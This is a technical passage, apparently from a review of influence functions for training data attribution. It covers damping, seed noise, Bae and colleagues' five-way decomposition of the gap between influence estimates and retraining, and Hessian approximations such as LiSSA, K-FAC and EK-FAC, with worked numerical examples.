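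Tuning the damping by LDS would require retraining many models, which defeats the purpose of a method that avoids retraining. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the original model. Let g be the gradient of the model's output on a test example. Let F be the average over training examples of each loss gradient times its own transpose, a common substitute for the Hessian. For damping λ and k = 1, 2, 3, compute

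tₖ = gᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g, and then ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃).

The ratio ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the damping is so strong that it treats all directions alike, and low when a few nearly flat directions dominate the estimate. The rule is to choose the λ that brings the average ξ over a set of test examples closest to 0.5.

Theory only partly supports this rule. Wang and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that increasing λ from zero at first improves the Pearson version of LDS. The target of 0.5 comes from experiments, and 0.4 or 0.6 works about as well. In six settings, from logistic regression to a music-generating transformer, the rule usually did much better than no damping and was often close to the best value. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of F's eigenvalues was much less dependable.

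### Stopping time

If training stops before convergence, the gradient of the training loss isn't zero, so further training changes the model even when no data is removed. Suppose training in the five-point regression, without weight decay, stops at θ = 0.9 instead of 1. Continuing on all five points raises θ by 0.1. If an experimenter instead deletes a point at (1, 0) before continuing, θ rises to 8/7, or about 1.143. The measured change is +0.243, but only 0.143 of it comes from the deletion. The experimenter can correct for this by training a control model on all the data for the same extra time and subtracting its change.

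The two extra epochs that Basu and colleagues ran on all of ImageNet served as a control. The share of test photographs with the right label among the model's top five guesses barely changed, rising from 92.302% to 92.336%, but individual losses changed a lot. The loss on a photograph of a kit fox fell by 0.679, about a quarter of its initial value, and the loss on one of a gila monster rose by 0.066, about 80% of its initial value.

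Shifts that vary between retraining runs, for example because the batches come in a different order, lower the correlation with influence estimates. A shift that is identical in every retrained model has no such effect, because adding a constant to every value leaves the correlation unchanged. A single control run can't measure the variation between runs, but Basu and colleagues also report high variability among the retraining results.

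Their model was not unusually far from convergence. The average size of its gradient, measured in batches of 128 images, was 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. Both numbers include noise from the choice of batch, so they are larger than the gradient on the full dataset would be. Still, the comparison suggests many ordinary image models would drift in the same way.

Stopping time also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that estimates for the MLP on MNIST had the highest LDS with weights from epoch 5, but epoch 5 was a poor choice for the ResNet-9. They call it an open question why more training can lower LDS. One possible reason is that they used the same damping at every epoch. As a network fits its training examples more closely, its gradients and curvature shrink, so the same damping has a stronger effect. Hong and colleagues' eight-layer MLP showed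 the opposite trend.

### Learning rate and optimizer

In theory, influence estimates should be more accurate after long training with a small learning rate. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* analyzes the exact sensitivity of the final parameters to an example's weight in the loss, computed by differentiating through the whole training run. This sensitivity converges to the influence estimate, plus a component along directions in which the training loss is completely flat, if the learning rate decays toward zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, the run settles in a local minimum, and some further conditions hold. The loss doesn't have to be convex.

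On a concrete-strength regression task, the correlation between the two kinds of prediction rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates. The flat directions made little difference to the predicted outputs. However, this correlation doesn't measure how well either prediction matches the results of retraining.

There is less evidence about the choice of optimizer. Basu and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST with Adam, RMSProp, gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent. Across these optimizers, the Spearman correlation was 0.56 ± 0.11 and the Pearson correlation was 0.72 ± 0.04. With 40 removals, sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 0.11 in the Spearman correlation, so there is no sign that the optimizer matters.

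### Seed noise in leave-one-out effects

Even fully converged networks can differ if they start from different weights or see the data in a different order. Let s be the standard deviation of a model's output across seeds, and let d be the true mean effect of removing one example. If we train with R independent seeds on the dataset with the example and R on the dataset without it, the measured effect has a standard error of s√(2/R). For d to be twice the standard error, R must be 8s²/d². If the effect is a tenth of the seed noise, R is 800, or 1,600 training runs in total.

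Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three MNIST digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained a two-layer convolutional network with ten seeds on all the training images, then repeated this with each training image left out in turn. They kept the weights from the last five epochs of every run, which gave 50 versions of each model.

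For each pair, they tested whether the mean change in test loss differed from zero. A small p-value means that seed noise would rarely produce a change that large. They applied the same test to the influence estimates, which also vary with the seed. The table gives the p-values averaged over all pairs:

| Dataset | What varied between runs | Actual effect | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | Initialization | 0.331 | 0.352 |
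| MNIST, three digits | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialization | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 |

Initialization was the larger source of noise, especially on MNIST. Elsewhere, the paper gives different values for the last row, 0.623 and 0.535. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on all 60,000 MNIST images and tested a sample of 1,000 pairs, the mean p-value of the actual effect was 0.761.

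These averages aren't literal probabilities. If no removal had any effect and the test were exact, the mean p-value would be 0.5. Averages above 0.5 suggest the test is too cautious, perhaps because it ignores the similarity between runs that start from the same weights.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that larger models are noisier. Their best evidence is a vision transformer fine-tuned on the three MNIST digits. With only the batch order varying, its mean p-value was 0.786, compared with 0.025 for the small convolutional network. They also report a smaller increase, to 0.370, from adding a third convolutional layer. But the paper's full list of results labels the three-layer runs as varying the initialization, and the comparable figure for two layers is 0.331, so the extra layer seems to have made little difference.

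In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. One of those images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. They propose a score based on how easily a statistical test can distinguish training with an example from training without it, and they found this score much more consistent across runs.

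A consistent score can still be inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that a simpler score, the cosine of the angle between two examples' gradients, was very stable on the MNIST digits, with a mean p-value of 0.003. The actual effects in the same setting were not stable at all, so the researchers consider the score overconfident.

### Averaging over seeds

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, average influence estimates did not correlate with average leave-one-out effects. The correlation was somewhat higher, but still weak, among the rare pairs with little noise. They conclude that influence estimates capture a small local change to the model, whereas retraining changes it more globally. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* attributes such low correlations mainly to noise.

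Ten seeds are too few to settle this because, by the formula above, we can reliably detect only effects at least 0.9 times as large as the seed noise. Saving five checkpoints per run adds little independent information. In the concrete-strength experiment, averaging over hundreds of seeds brought the correlation between predicted and actual mean outputs close to 0.9. Runs on the full and reduced datasets used independent seeds, so the result didn't depend on matching the runs.

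Those predictions didn't come from influence functions, but influence estimates correlated at about 0.9 with predictions of the same kind on the same task. If both figures applied to the same set of removals, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining would be at least 0.62. That makes the noise explanation plausible for this small network, but a direct test would be better evidence.

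Averaging over seeds is much less practical on larger datasets. Vary and colleagues' noise ratio of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 applies to random subsets of half the data. If the effects of examples add up, the variance between such subsets is n/4 times the variance between single-example effects. With n = 50,000, the noise ratio for single deletions would be about 43,000. Even a perfect attribution method would then need roughly 180,000 seeds per deletion to reach a correlation of 0.9.

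Matching the runs can reduce the noise. In the GPT2-small experiment in *LoRIF*, deleting an example reduced its batch from eight examples to seven and left every later batch unchanged, so any effect of the seed common to all the deletions cancels out. Matching works best when training is short enough that the matched runs stay close together, as in fine-tuning.

Researchers can also average the influence estimates over several trained models. Vary and colleagues approximate the resulting correlation as ρ/√(1 + c/E), where E is the number of models, c is the ratio of noise to signal in the estimates across random subsets, and ρ is the correlation without that noise. With c = 3, one model would reach half of ρ and ten models would reach 88% of it. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large ensemble to within 0.01 from only two models.

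Averages can also hide effects that matter. Panda and colleagues give the example of one deletion that always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and another that raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Both have the same mean effect, but the second matters more to someone who trains many models and keeps the best.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* tested how much the choice of measure matters by ranking random subsets of training data by their effect on the mean output and, separately, on its variance across seeds. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about what would be expected by chance. Retraining confirmed that influence estimates had identified some MNIST images whose removal reduced the variance, but in the broader tests the estimates predicted changes in variance poorly.

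### Removing groups

Removing several examples at once increases the effect without increasing the seed noise. If m examples push the output in the same direction by similar amounts, removing them all has about m times the effect of removing one, so detecting it takes about 1/m² as many seeds. For 100 such examples, that is about 10,000 times fewer seeds. In a random group, many of the effects cancel out, so the typical effect grows only as √m, and a group of 100 needs about 100 times fewer seeds than a single example.

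But removing a larger group also moves the model further from the weights at which the influence formula evaluates gradients and curvature. In a preliminary test on Iris, Basu and colleagues found that estimates were accurate for small groups but poor for large ones. For ResNet-18, correlations across group sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, so removing groups was not enough to produce good agreement in that network.

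## Five reasons the estimate differs from retraining

Seed noise explains part of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining, but the two would differ even without it because they correspond to different optimization problems. Bae and colleagues go from one to the other in five steps, each changing one thing, and measure how much the model changes at each step. Three of the resulting differences, which they call gaps, are between the correct solutions to two different problems. The other two, which they call errors, come from solving a problem only approximately.

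### From retraining to the estimate

θˢ denotes the trained weights, which may not have converged. The table applies the steps to the five-point regression with z = (2, 4) deleted, so ε = −1/5. Training stopped early at θˢ = 0.9, and the damping is λ = 0.4. Each value of θ is the one training would reach if it fully minimized the objective in its row.

| Procedure | Objective | Starting point | Resulting θ |
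|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) | Original initialization | 0 |
| Warm-start retraining | The same | θˢ | 0 |
| Warm-start retraining with damping | R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | 0.30 |
| PBRF | As above, with a Bregman term in place of R(θ) | θˢ | 0.17 |
| Linearized PBRF | A quadratic approximation of the PBRF objective | θˢ | 0.46 |
| Influence estimate | An approximate solution of the linearized PBRF | θˢ | 0.46 |

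Cold-start and warm-start retraining minimize the same function from different starting points, and the difference between their results is the warm-start gap. The gap is zero in the regression because the minimum is unique, but it can be large when a model has more weights than the data determine. For example, suppose the model y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is trained on two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labeled 1. Gradient descent from weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). If we delete the second example and retrain from (0, 0), θ₂ never moves, and training ends at (1, 0). If we continue from (1, 1) instead, neither weight moves because the model already fits the remaining example, so it still predicts 1 for the deleted one. Removing more data tends to widen the gap.

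Damping causes the proximity gap. Adding λI to the Hessian has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the objective, so a damped estimate approximates warm-start retraining with a penalty for moving away from the current weights. In the regression, the penalty keeps θ at 0.30 instead of letting it reach 0. A larger λ widens the gap. Bae and colleagues note that the penalty resembles early stopping, since gradient descent also stays near its starting point if it takes only a few steps.

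The non-convergence gap comes from the drift that further training causes when the original training stopped early. Bae and colleagues remove this drift by replacing the training loss with a function that θˢ already minimizes. The result is the proximal Bregman response function:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimize (1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training example i. If Lᵢ(y) is the loss on that example as a function of the output y, the Bregman divergence Dᵢ is

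Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

Dᵢ is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the current output yˢ. For a convex loss it is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't changed, so the sum of these terms penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training data. For squared error, Dᵢ is ½(y − yˢ)². The true label drops out, and the model is in effect learning to reproduce its own earlier predictions. The second part of the objective is ε L(z, θ). Because ε = −1/n, it rewards a higher loss on the deleted example. The last part is the damping penalty from the previous step.

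In the regression, switching to the PBRF moves θ from 0.30 to 0.17, because the ordinary training loss still pulls θ from 0.9 toward 1 and the Bregman term does not. The gap shrinks as the original training gets closer to convergence, as Bae and colleagues found when they increased an MLP's training time from 100 to 9,000 epochs.

Linearization error is the difference between the PBRF and its linearized version, which treats the outputs as linear in the weights, the loss as quadratic in the outputs, and the deleted example's loss as linear. In the regression, only the last approximation causes error. It ignores the curvature lost by deleting (2, 4), so the estimate moves θ by −0.44 instead of −0.73. The error grows with the size of the removal weight and with how sharply the PBRF curves.

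Solver error comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian product, which is necessary for any large network. The regression has no solver error because inverting its Hessian takes a single division. More damping reduces both solver error and linearization error but widens the proximity gap.

The steps can partly cancel, so the sum of their sizes is an upper bound on the disagreement between the estimate and retraining. In the regression, the sizes add up to about 0.73, but the estimate differs from retraining by only 0.46.

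The PBRF also explains why the Gauss-Newton matrix G appears in the formula. The Bregman divergence has zero slope at the current outputs, so the terms that the full Hessian adds to G vanish, and the curvature of the PBRF objective at θˢ is exactly G + λI. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton estimate as exact influence on the PBRF. It is exact only for the slope at ε = 0, so linearization error remains when the example is removed entirely.

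### The sizes of the five terms

For each model and dataset, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They ran cold-start retraining for one and a half times the original number of epochs, and ran every procedure that starts from θˢ for half the original number. They measured each term as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. These are some of the results:

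| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Eight-layer autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
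| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, newspaper text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The three gaps account for nearly all of the disagreement in the neural networks. The only exception is AlexNet on MNIST, where the proximity gap is smaller than the solver error. Numbers in different rows aren't comparable.

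These distances probably overstate how much the gaps distort the effect of a deletion. The warm-start gap for ResNet-20 was 4.433 ± 0.059, so it was almost the same size whichever image was removed. Most of it likely comes from restarting training and would appear even if no image were removed. Bae and colleagues don't report a control with no image removed for this measurement.

Correlations between estimated and actual changes in test loss are a better test, because they depend on how the changes differ from one deletion to another. For the MLP on MNIST, influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF, 0.01 with cold-start retraining and 0.35 with warm-start retraining. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.76 with the PBRF, −0.06 with cold-start retraining and 0.09 with warm-start retraining.

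The match with the PBRF varied more widely across the other networks. AlexNet also reached 0.99 and VGG13 reached 0.77, but LeNet had a Spearman correlation of only 0.52 despite a Pearson correlation of 0.93, probably because the estimates matched a few large effects well but often ranked the small ones in the wrong order. With 20 deletions, the 95% interval around 0.76 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Elsewhere in the paper, Bae and colleagues give 0.91 instead of 0.99 for what appears to be the same MLP. Even so, the estimates clearly match the PBRF much better than they match retraining.

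Bae and colleagues also ran an experiment with ordinary retraining instead of the Bregman objective. They continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and added the difference between the two sets of weights to θˢ. For the MLP on MNIST, this raised the Spearman correlation from −0.14 to 0.53. These estimates used the full Hessian, so the baseline differs from the 0.35 above. The correlation also rose on the other three datasets, but stayed below the PBRF's on each. Extra training therefore seems to cause much of the mismatch with warm-start retraining. Subtracting the drift in the weights can change the correlation because the effect of a given weight change on the test loss depends on the starting weights.

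### What a higher-order series can correct

A higher-order series in the removal weight approximates a response function more closely than a straight line does, so it can reduce linearization error. It can't reduce the solver error or the three gaps, which are differences between response functions. Linearization error makes up less than 0.01% of the sum of the five terms for ResNet-20 and about 3% for the transformer, so even a perfect higher-order correction would barely improve agreement with single-example retraining in either network.

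The two-weight model shows why even an infinite series can't close the warm-start gap. As the weight of the second example falls, the minimum stays at (1, 1) until the weight reaches zero. Every derivative of the response function at ε = 0 is therefore zero, so a series of any length predicts no change. But cold-start retraining without the example ends at (1, 0). The result jumps only at full removal, so no measurement at the original weights can detect the jump.

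Higher-order terms can help more with group removal. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data from the MNIST MLP, linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also rose. Even a perfect correction for linearization error would therefore leave a difference from cold-start retraining that grows with the size of the group. None of the five terms includes the error from treating the test loss as linear in the weights, which requires its own correction.

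### How long predictions hold during retraining

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examine five assumptions behind influence estimates and find that four are less of a problem than they seem:

- The loss is convex. They prove that an invertible Hessian is enough: a small change in an example's weight moves a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) only slightly, and the usual formula gives the direction. Retraining may still end up at another point.
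- The Hessian is invertible in practice. In their ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularization was around 0.0001, far too weak to compensate. They avoid the problem by restricting the calculation to the directions with the largest curvature.
- The path of training doesn't matter. Methods that follow the training run can take the path into account.
- The effects of training steps add up independently. TracIn, a method that adds up products of training and test gradients from several points in training, relies on this. It ignores how a change at one step alters all the later steps, and Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term.
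- The final weights change in proportion to the removal weight, as long as that weight is small. This is the assumption they consider a real limitation.

Their argument concerns two training runs with the same starting weights and the same batches, one on the original loss and one with an example's weight changed by ε. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all T steps. They prove that

‖θ_ε,T − θ_0,T‖ ≤ C|ε|S · (1 + exp(2AS)).

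The constant C bounds how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A bounds how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. A step with learning rate η can multiply an existing difference between the runs by at most 1 + ηA. These factors multiply across steps, which produces the exponential.

This bound is a worst case. In the five-point regression, the difference between the runs settles at a fixed value if the learning rate is small, however long training lasts. The bound also limits the distance between the runs, not the prediction error, and a large distance could still be proportional to ε. But as the runs separate, the gradients and curvature at the starting weights become less useful for predicting later training.

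Schioppa and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the worst case by increasing the weight of 16 training examples and continuing to train BERT on movie-review sentiment and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In both networks, the distance between the runs grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

They then tested the predictions by reducing the weight of one training example at a time, for 32 examples. After each retraining step, they compared the change in loss on 16 test examples with the influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at only about 0.3 and then declined more slowly than BERT's. The correlation also faded for a vision transformer and for T5, another language model. Conjugate gradient, a solver that requires a Hessian without negative curvature, gave correlations around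 zero throughout, so they used a related method without that requirement.

The size of the reweighting may have contributed to the fading. Schioppa and colleagues subtracted 1/100 of the example's loss at every step. If the batch loss is an average, as is usual, an example in CIFAR-10 normally has a weight of 1/50,000, so they subtracted 500 times as much as removal requires and trained the model to get the example wrong.

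Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, subtracted the correct 1/n and averaged over 100 random batch orders. They found that estimates from gradient-only methods faded, while influence estimates from two standard solvers did not. Some of these influence estimates improved with further training, but they never matched the results as well as the gradient-only methods did at their best. Agreement was much lower for BERT and an image network than for small networks on tabular data. Fading is well supported for gradient-only methods, but for influence estimates it seems to depend on the size of the reweighting or on averaging.

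### Whether the PBRF rescues influence estimates

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence estimates in neural networks accurately approximate something other than the effect of retraining, and propose the PBRF as an alternative gold standard. Many researchers have accepted this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid unrealistic assumptions, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) introduces it as the quantity that group influence estimates approximate.

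Schioppa and colleagues object that the argument depends on convexity. This is a fair criticism of the classical derivation in the paper, but it applies less to the PBRF, which only requires the loss to be convex as a function of the outputs. With λ > 0, both penalties in the PBRF objective are zero at θˢ and their sum is positive everywhere else, so at ε = 0, θˢ is the unique minimum even if the training loss has many minima.

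The more serious objection is that agreement with the PBRF is a weak test. The influence estimate is the tangent to the PBRF, so a high correlation shows only that the PBRF is nearly linear and that the solver works. This helps in comparing solvers but gives no information about the three gaps. Wei and colleagues similarly describe the PBRF as tailored to influence functions. They prefer to compare estimates with the results of further training on the ordinary loss, after subtracting the effect of the extra training itself.

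The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* argues that people usually want to know what the model would be like without the example, and that the PBRF doesn't tell them. One commenter adds that learning an example and then unlearning it is different from never having seen it. In the two-weight model, for example, the PBRF leaves the weights at (1, 1), so the model still predicts 1 for the deleted example, whereas a model that never saw it would predict 0. Someone who wants to know whether a model could answer a question without a certain document would get the wrong answer from the PBRF.

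*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that influence functions also can't account for when an example appeared in training, or for which of several equally good solutions the optimizer tends to reach. The PBRF has the same limitation because it depends only on the final weights. If a model trained on web text and then on curated conversations, swapping the two stages would not change the estimates if training happened to end at the same weights.

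*Distributional Training Data Attribution* defends influence estimates as approximations to retraining, rather than to the PBRF. It treats the trained weights as a random draw from a distribution concentrated on the weights with the lowest loss. Shifting each draw by the influence estimate gives approximately the distribution for the dataset with one example reweighted, and no other smooth shift does better when the change in that example's weight is small enough. The proof assumes, among other things, that the reweighted example has the same loss at all the lowest-loss weights. It also covers only small changes in the example's weight, so it doesn't rule out a jump at full removal like the one in the two-weight model.

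For some tasks, the choice of target matters little. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in their MNIST subset, then ranked every image by its estimated influence on its own loss. The top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabeled images when they ranked by the PBRF, and influence estimates did similarly well. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions by relabeling influential training examples and fine-tuning on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this worked much better than using random examples, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2%. Both tasks require only a local change to an existing model.

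Deciding whether to leave a data source out of the next training run is different, because that run will start from scratch. The evidence for that decision has to come from cold-start retraining, for example on random subsets of the data. A comment on the forum post cites one such test, in which influence estimates correlated with the behavior of models trained on random halves of the data. Schioppa and colleagues therefore go too far in calling it incorrect to evaluate influence estimates against retraining from scratch. The estimates may predict the results of such retraining in some settings, but a correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF can't show which ones.

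## Approximating the Hessian and the accuracy lost

The influence formula requires the inverse Hessian, but a network with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a ResNet-9 with two million weights, the Hessian has about 4 trillion entries and would fill 16 terabytes at four bytes each. For a language model with 100 million weights, it would fill 40 petabytes.

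The formula uses H⁻¹ only to multiply a gradient v. An iterative solver can find the product H⁻¹v without computing H⁻¹, while a structured approximation replaces H with a simpler matrix that is easy to invert. Both methods usually start from the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, G + λI, instead of H.

### Iterative solvers

A solver needs only products of the form Gx. Automatic differentiation can compute one in roughly the time and memory of a few gradient calculations, without ever storing G. The vector x that solves (G + λI)x = v also minimizes

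½ xᵀ(G + λI)x − xᵀv,

so a solver can find it by moving downhill.

Conjugate gradients chooses each direction so that a new step doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it finishes in at most p steps, and it gets close much sooner if the eigenvalues form a few clusters. But it works poorly when the Hessian-vector products are estimated from small random batches, and computing each product exactly takes a pass over the whole training set.

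Koh and Liang therefore used LiSSA, which copes better with noise. It repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α[(G̃ₖ + λI)xₖ − v],

where G̃ₖ is an estimate of G from a random batch and α is the step size. Without the noise, the steps add up to a matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which converges if α is less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of G + λI.

In the five-point regression, G is 1.6 and the gradient for (2, 4) is −4. With α = 0.25, no damping and a start at x = 0, the estimated weight change is −0.2 after one step, −0.32 after two and −0.39 after three, and it converges to −0.5. With the same α, a flat direction with a curvature of 0.001 needs about 2,800 steps to get halfway to its limit. The steepest direction limits α, so a network with both steep and flat directions can need thousands of steps.

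*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping LiSSA after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. Public implementations also tend to start from x = v, which would be the answer if the Hessian were the identity matrix. A run that stops too soon therefore gives a result somewhere between v and the true inverse Hessian times v.

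Estimating the Hessian from random batches adds variance. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (Koh, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to make an image network forget one class of CIFAR-10. Random sampling needed 1,300 images to estimate the Hessian well enough for the best result, while sampling images according to the network's own class probabilities needed 900. The advantage shrank as the samples grew, so more computation can also reduce this error. The test measured forgetting but not agreement with retraining.

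### Layer blocks and Kronecker factors

The simplest structured approximation keeps one block of G for each layer and sets the entries that link different layers to zero, so each block can be inverted separately. The approximation is good only if the layers act more or less independently.

In a ReLU network, each output is piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer, so the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix are equal within each layer's block wherever the second derivatives exist. They differ only in the cross-layer entries, which the block-diagonal approximation drops.

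A single block can still be too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces the block with two small matrices. For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs a and the loss gradient s at its outputs. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

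G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ssᵀ.

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so inverting the block only requires inverting A and S, which have a million entries each. K-FAC calculates s using labels drawn from the model's own predictions, because for squared error and cross-entropy the average over such labels gives the Gauss-Newton matrix.

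K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages, and these are equal only if the two factors are uncorrelated. Suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two examples, one with a = 2 and s = 2 and the other with a = 0 and s = 0. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2 · 2 = 4. If one example instead has a = 2 and s = 0 and the other has a = 0 and s = 2, the true curvature is 0 and K-FAC still gives 4. K-FAC is exact in the five-point regression because s has the same spread at every x when the labels are drawn from the model.

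George and colleagues proposed a correction, EK-FAC, in 2018. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which takes another pass over the data. In the one-weight layer this gives the right answer both times, because there is only one direction. In a larger layer, K-FAC's eigenvectors may also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them.

Zhu and Cangelosi bound EK-FAC's error in the product with v by

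‖(Λ_true + λI)⁻¹ − (Λ_EK + λI)⁻¹‖ · ‖v‖,

where Λ_true and Λ_EK contain the true and the fitted eigenvalues. But they assume that EK-FAC has the right eigenvectors, so the bound leaves out the error it can't correct. This error is also fixed once the factors have been fitted, whereas more steps make an iterative solver more accurate.

EK-FAC is still a common choice for language models because it can be fitted once and reused for every query. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses it further by projecting training gradients onto some of EK-FAC's directions and storing one bit per coordinate.

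### The identity matrix

The most drastic approximation replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, so the influence score is the dot product of the training and test gradients. Very strong damping has the same effect on the ranking, because (G + λI)⁻¹ approaches a multiple of the identity as λ grows.

In the five-point regression, this gives an estimated weight change of (1/5) · (−4) = −0.8. That is closer to the true change of −1 than the influence estimate of −0.5, but its size is arbitrary, because multiplying every loss by 100 would change it to −80.

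Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix changes only the scale of the scores when there is one weight, but can also change their order when there are more. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, with no interaction between them, and the test gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 0) scores 1 with either the identity or the true inverse. An example with gradient (0, 0.1) scores 0.1 with the identity but 10 with the true inverse, because the second weight's low curvature means the same gradient moves it 100 times as far as it would with a curvature of 1.

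### The accuracy lost at each step

Hong and colleagues compared the full Hessian with four approximations on their small MLPs for digit images. The MLPs used Tanh activations, which are smooth and curved. To measure each approximation's error, they multiplied training gradients by the approximation's inverse and then by the full Hessian, and checked how far the results were from the original gradients.

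A lower error generally went with a higher LDS. The overall order was

full Hessian ≳ Gauss-Newton > block-diagonal Gauss-Newton > EK-FAC > K-FAC.

The table shows how much of the total drop in LDS came from each step from the full Hessian to K-FAC, with that step's share of the approximation error in brackets.

| Hidden layers, width, epochs | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Gauss-Newton to blocks | Blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
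|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 10 | 72% (4%) | 13% (7%) | −2% (30%) | 18% (60%) |
| 8, 16, 100 | 19% (3%) | 26% (13%) | 30% (27%) | 24% (58%) |
| 8, 16, 1,000 | 5% (0%) | 47% (8%) | 9% (51%) | 39% (41%) |
| 4, 16, 100 | 40% (0%) | 25% (9%) | 12% (39%) | 24% (52%) |
| 1, 16, 100 | 12% (0%) | 9% (7%) | 34% (29%) | 46% (65%) |
| 1, 32, 100 | 12% (1%) | 47% (20%) | 10% (9%) | 31% (70%) |
| 1, 64, 100 | 19% (4%) | 25% (22%) | 21% (39%) | 35% (35%) |
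| 1, 128, 100 | 14% (9%) | 43% (20%) | 10% (26%) | 32% (45%) |

These percentages are shares of a total that varies between rows, so 47% in one row can be a smaller loss than 20% in another. The four shares in each row add up to 100%, although the paper's text describes the 72% as percentage points of LDS.

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the drop in LDS. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC causes the largest share of the error in six of the eight settings, but the largest share of the drop in LDS in only two. Ignoring the links between layers lowers LDS the most in three settings, although it never accounts for more than 22% of the error. Large errors in some directions evidently matter less for predicting retraining than small errors in others.

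Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix causes 72% of the loss in LDS after 10 epochs of training, but only 5% after 1,000. The term that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops shrinks as the network fits its training data. People use the Gauss-Newton matrix partly to deal with networks that haven't converged, yet the replacement causes a larger share of the loss early in training. The methods' scores also move closer together late in training, so a better approximation improves them less.

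Depth widens the gaps between methods, partly because it strengthens the coupling between layers. K-FAC's eigenvectors also match the true ones less well in deeper networks. This mismatch limits EK-FAC too, and Zhu and Cangelosi's bound does not account for it. Width has little effect on the ranking of the methods or the size of the gaps.

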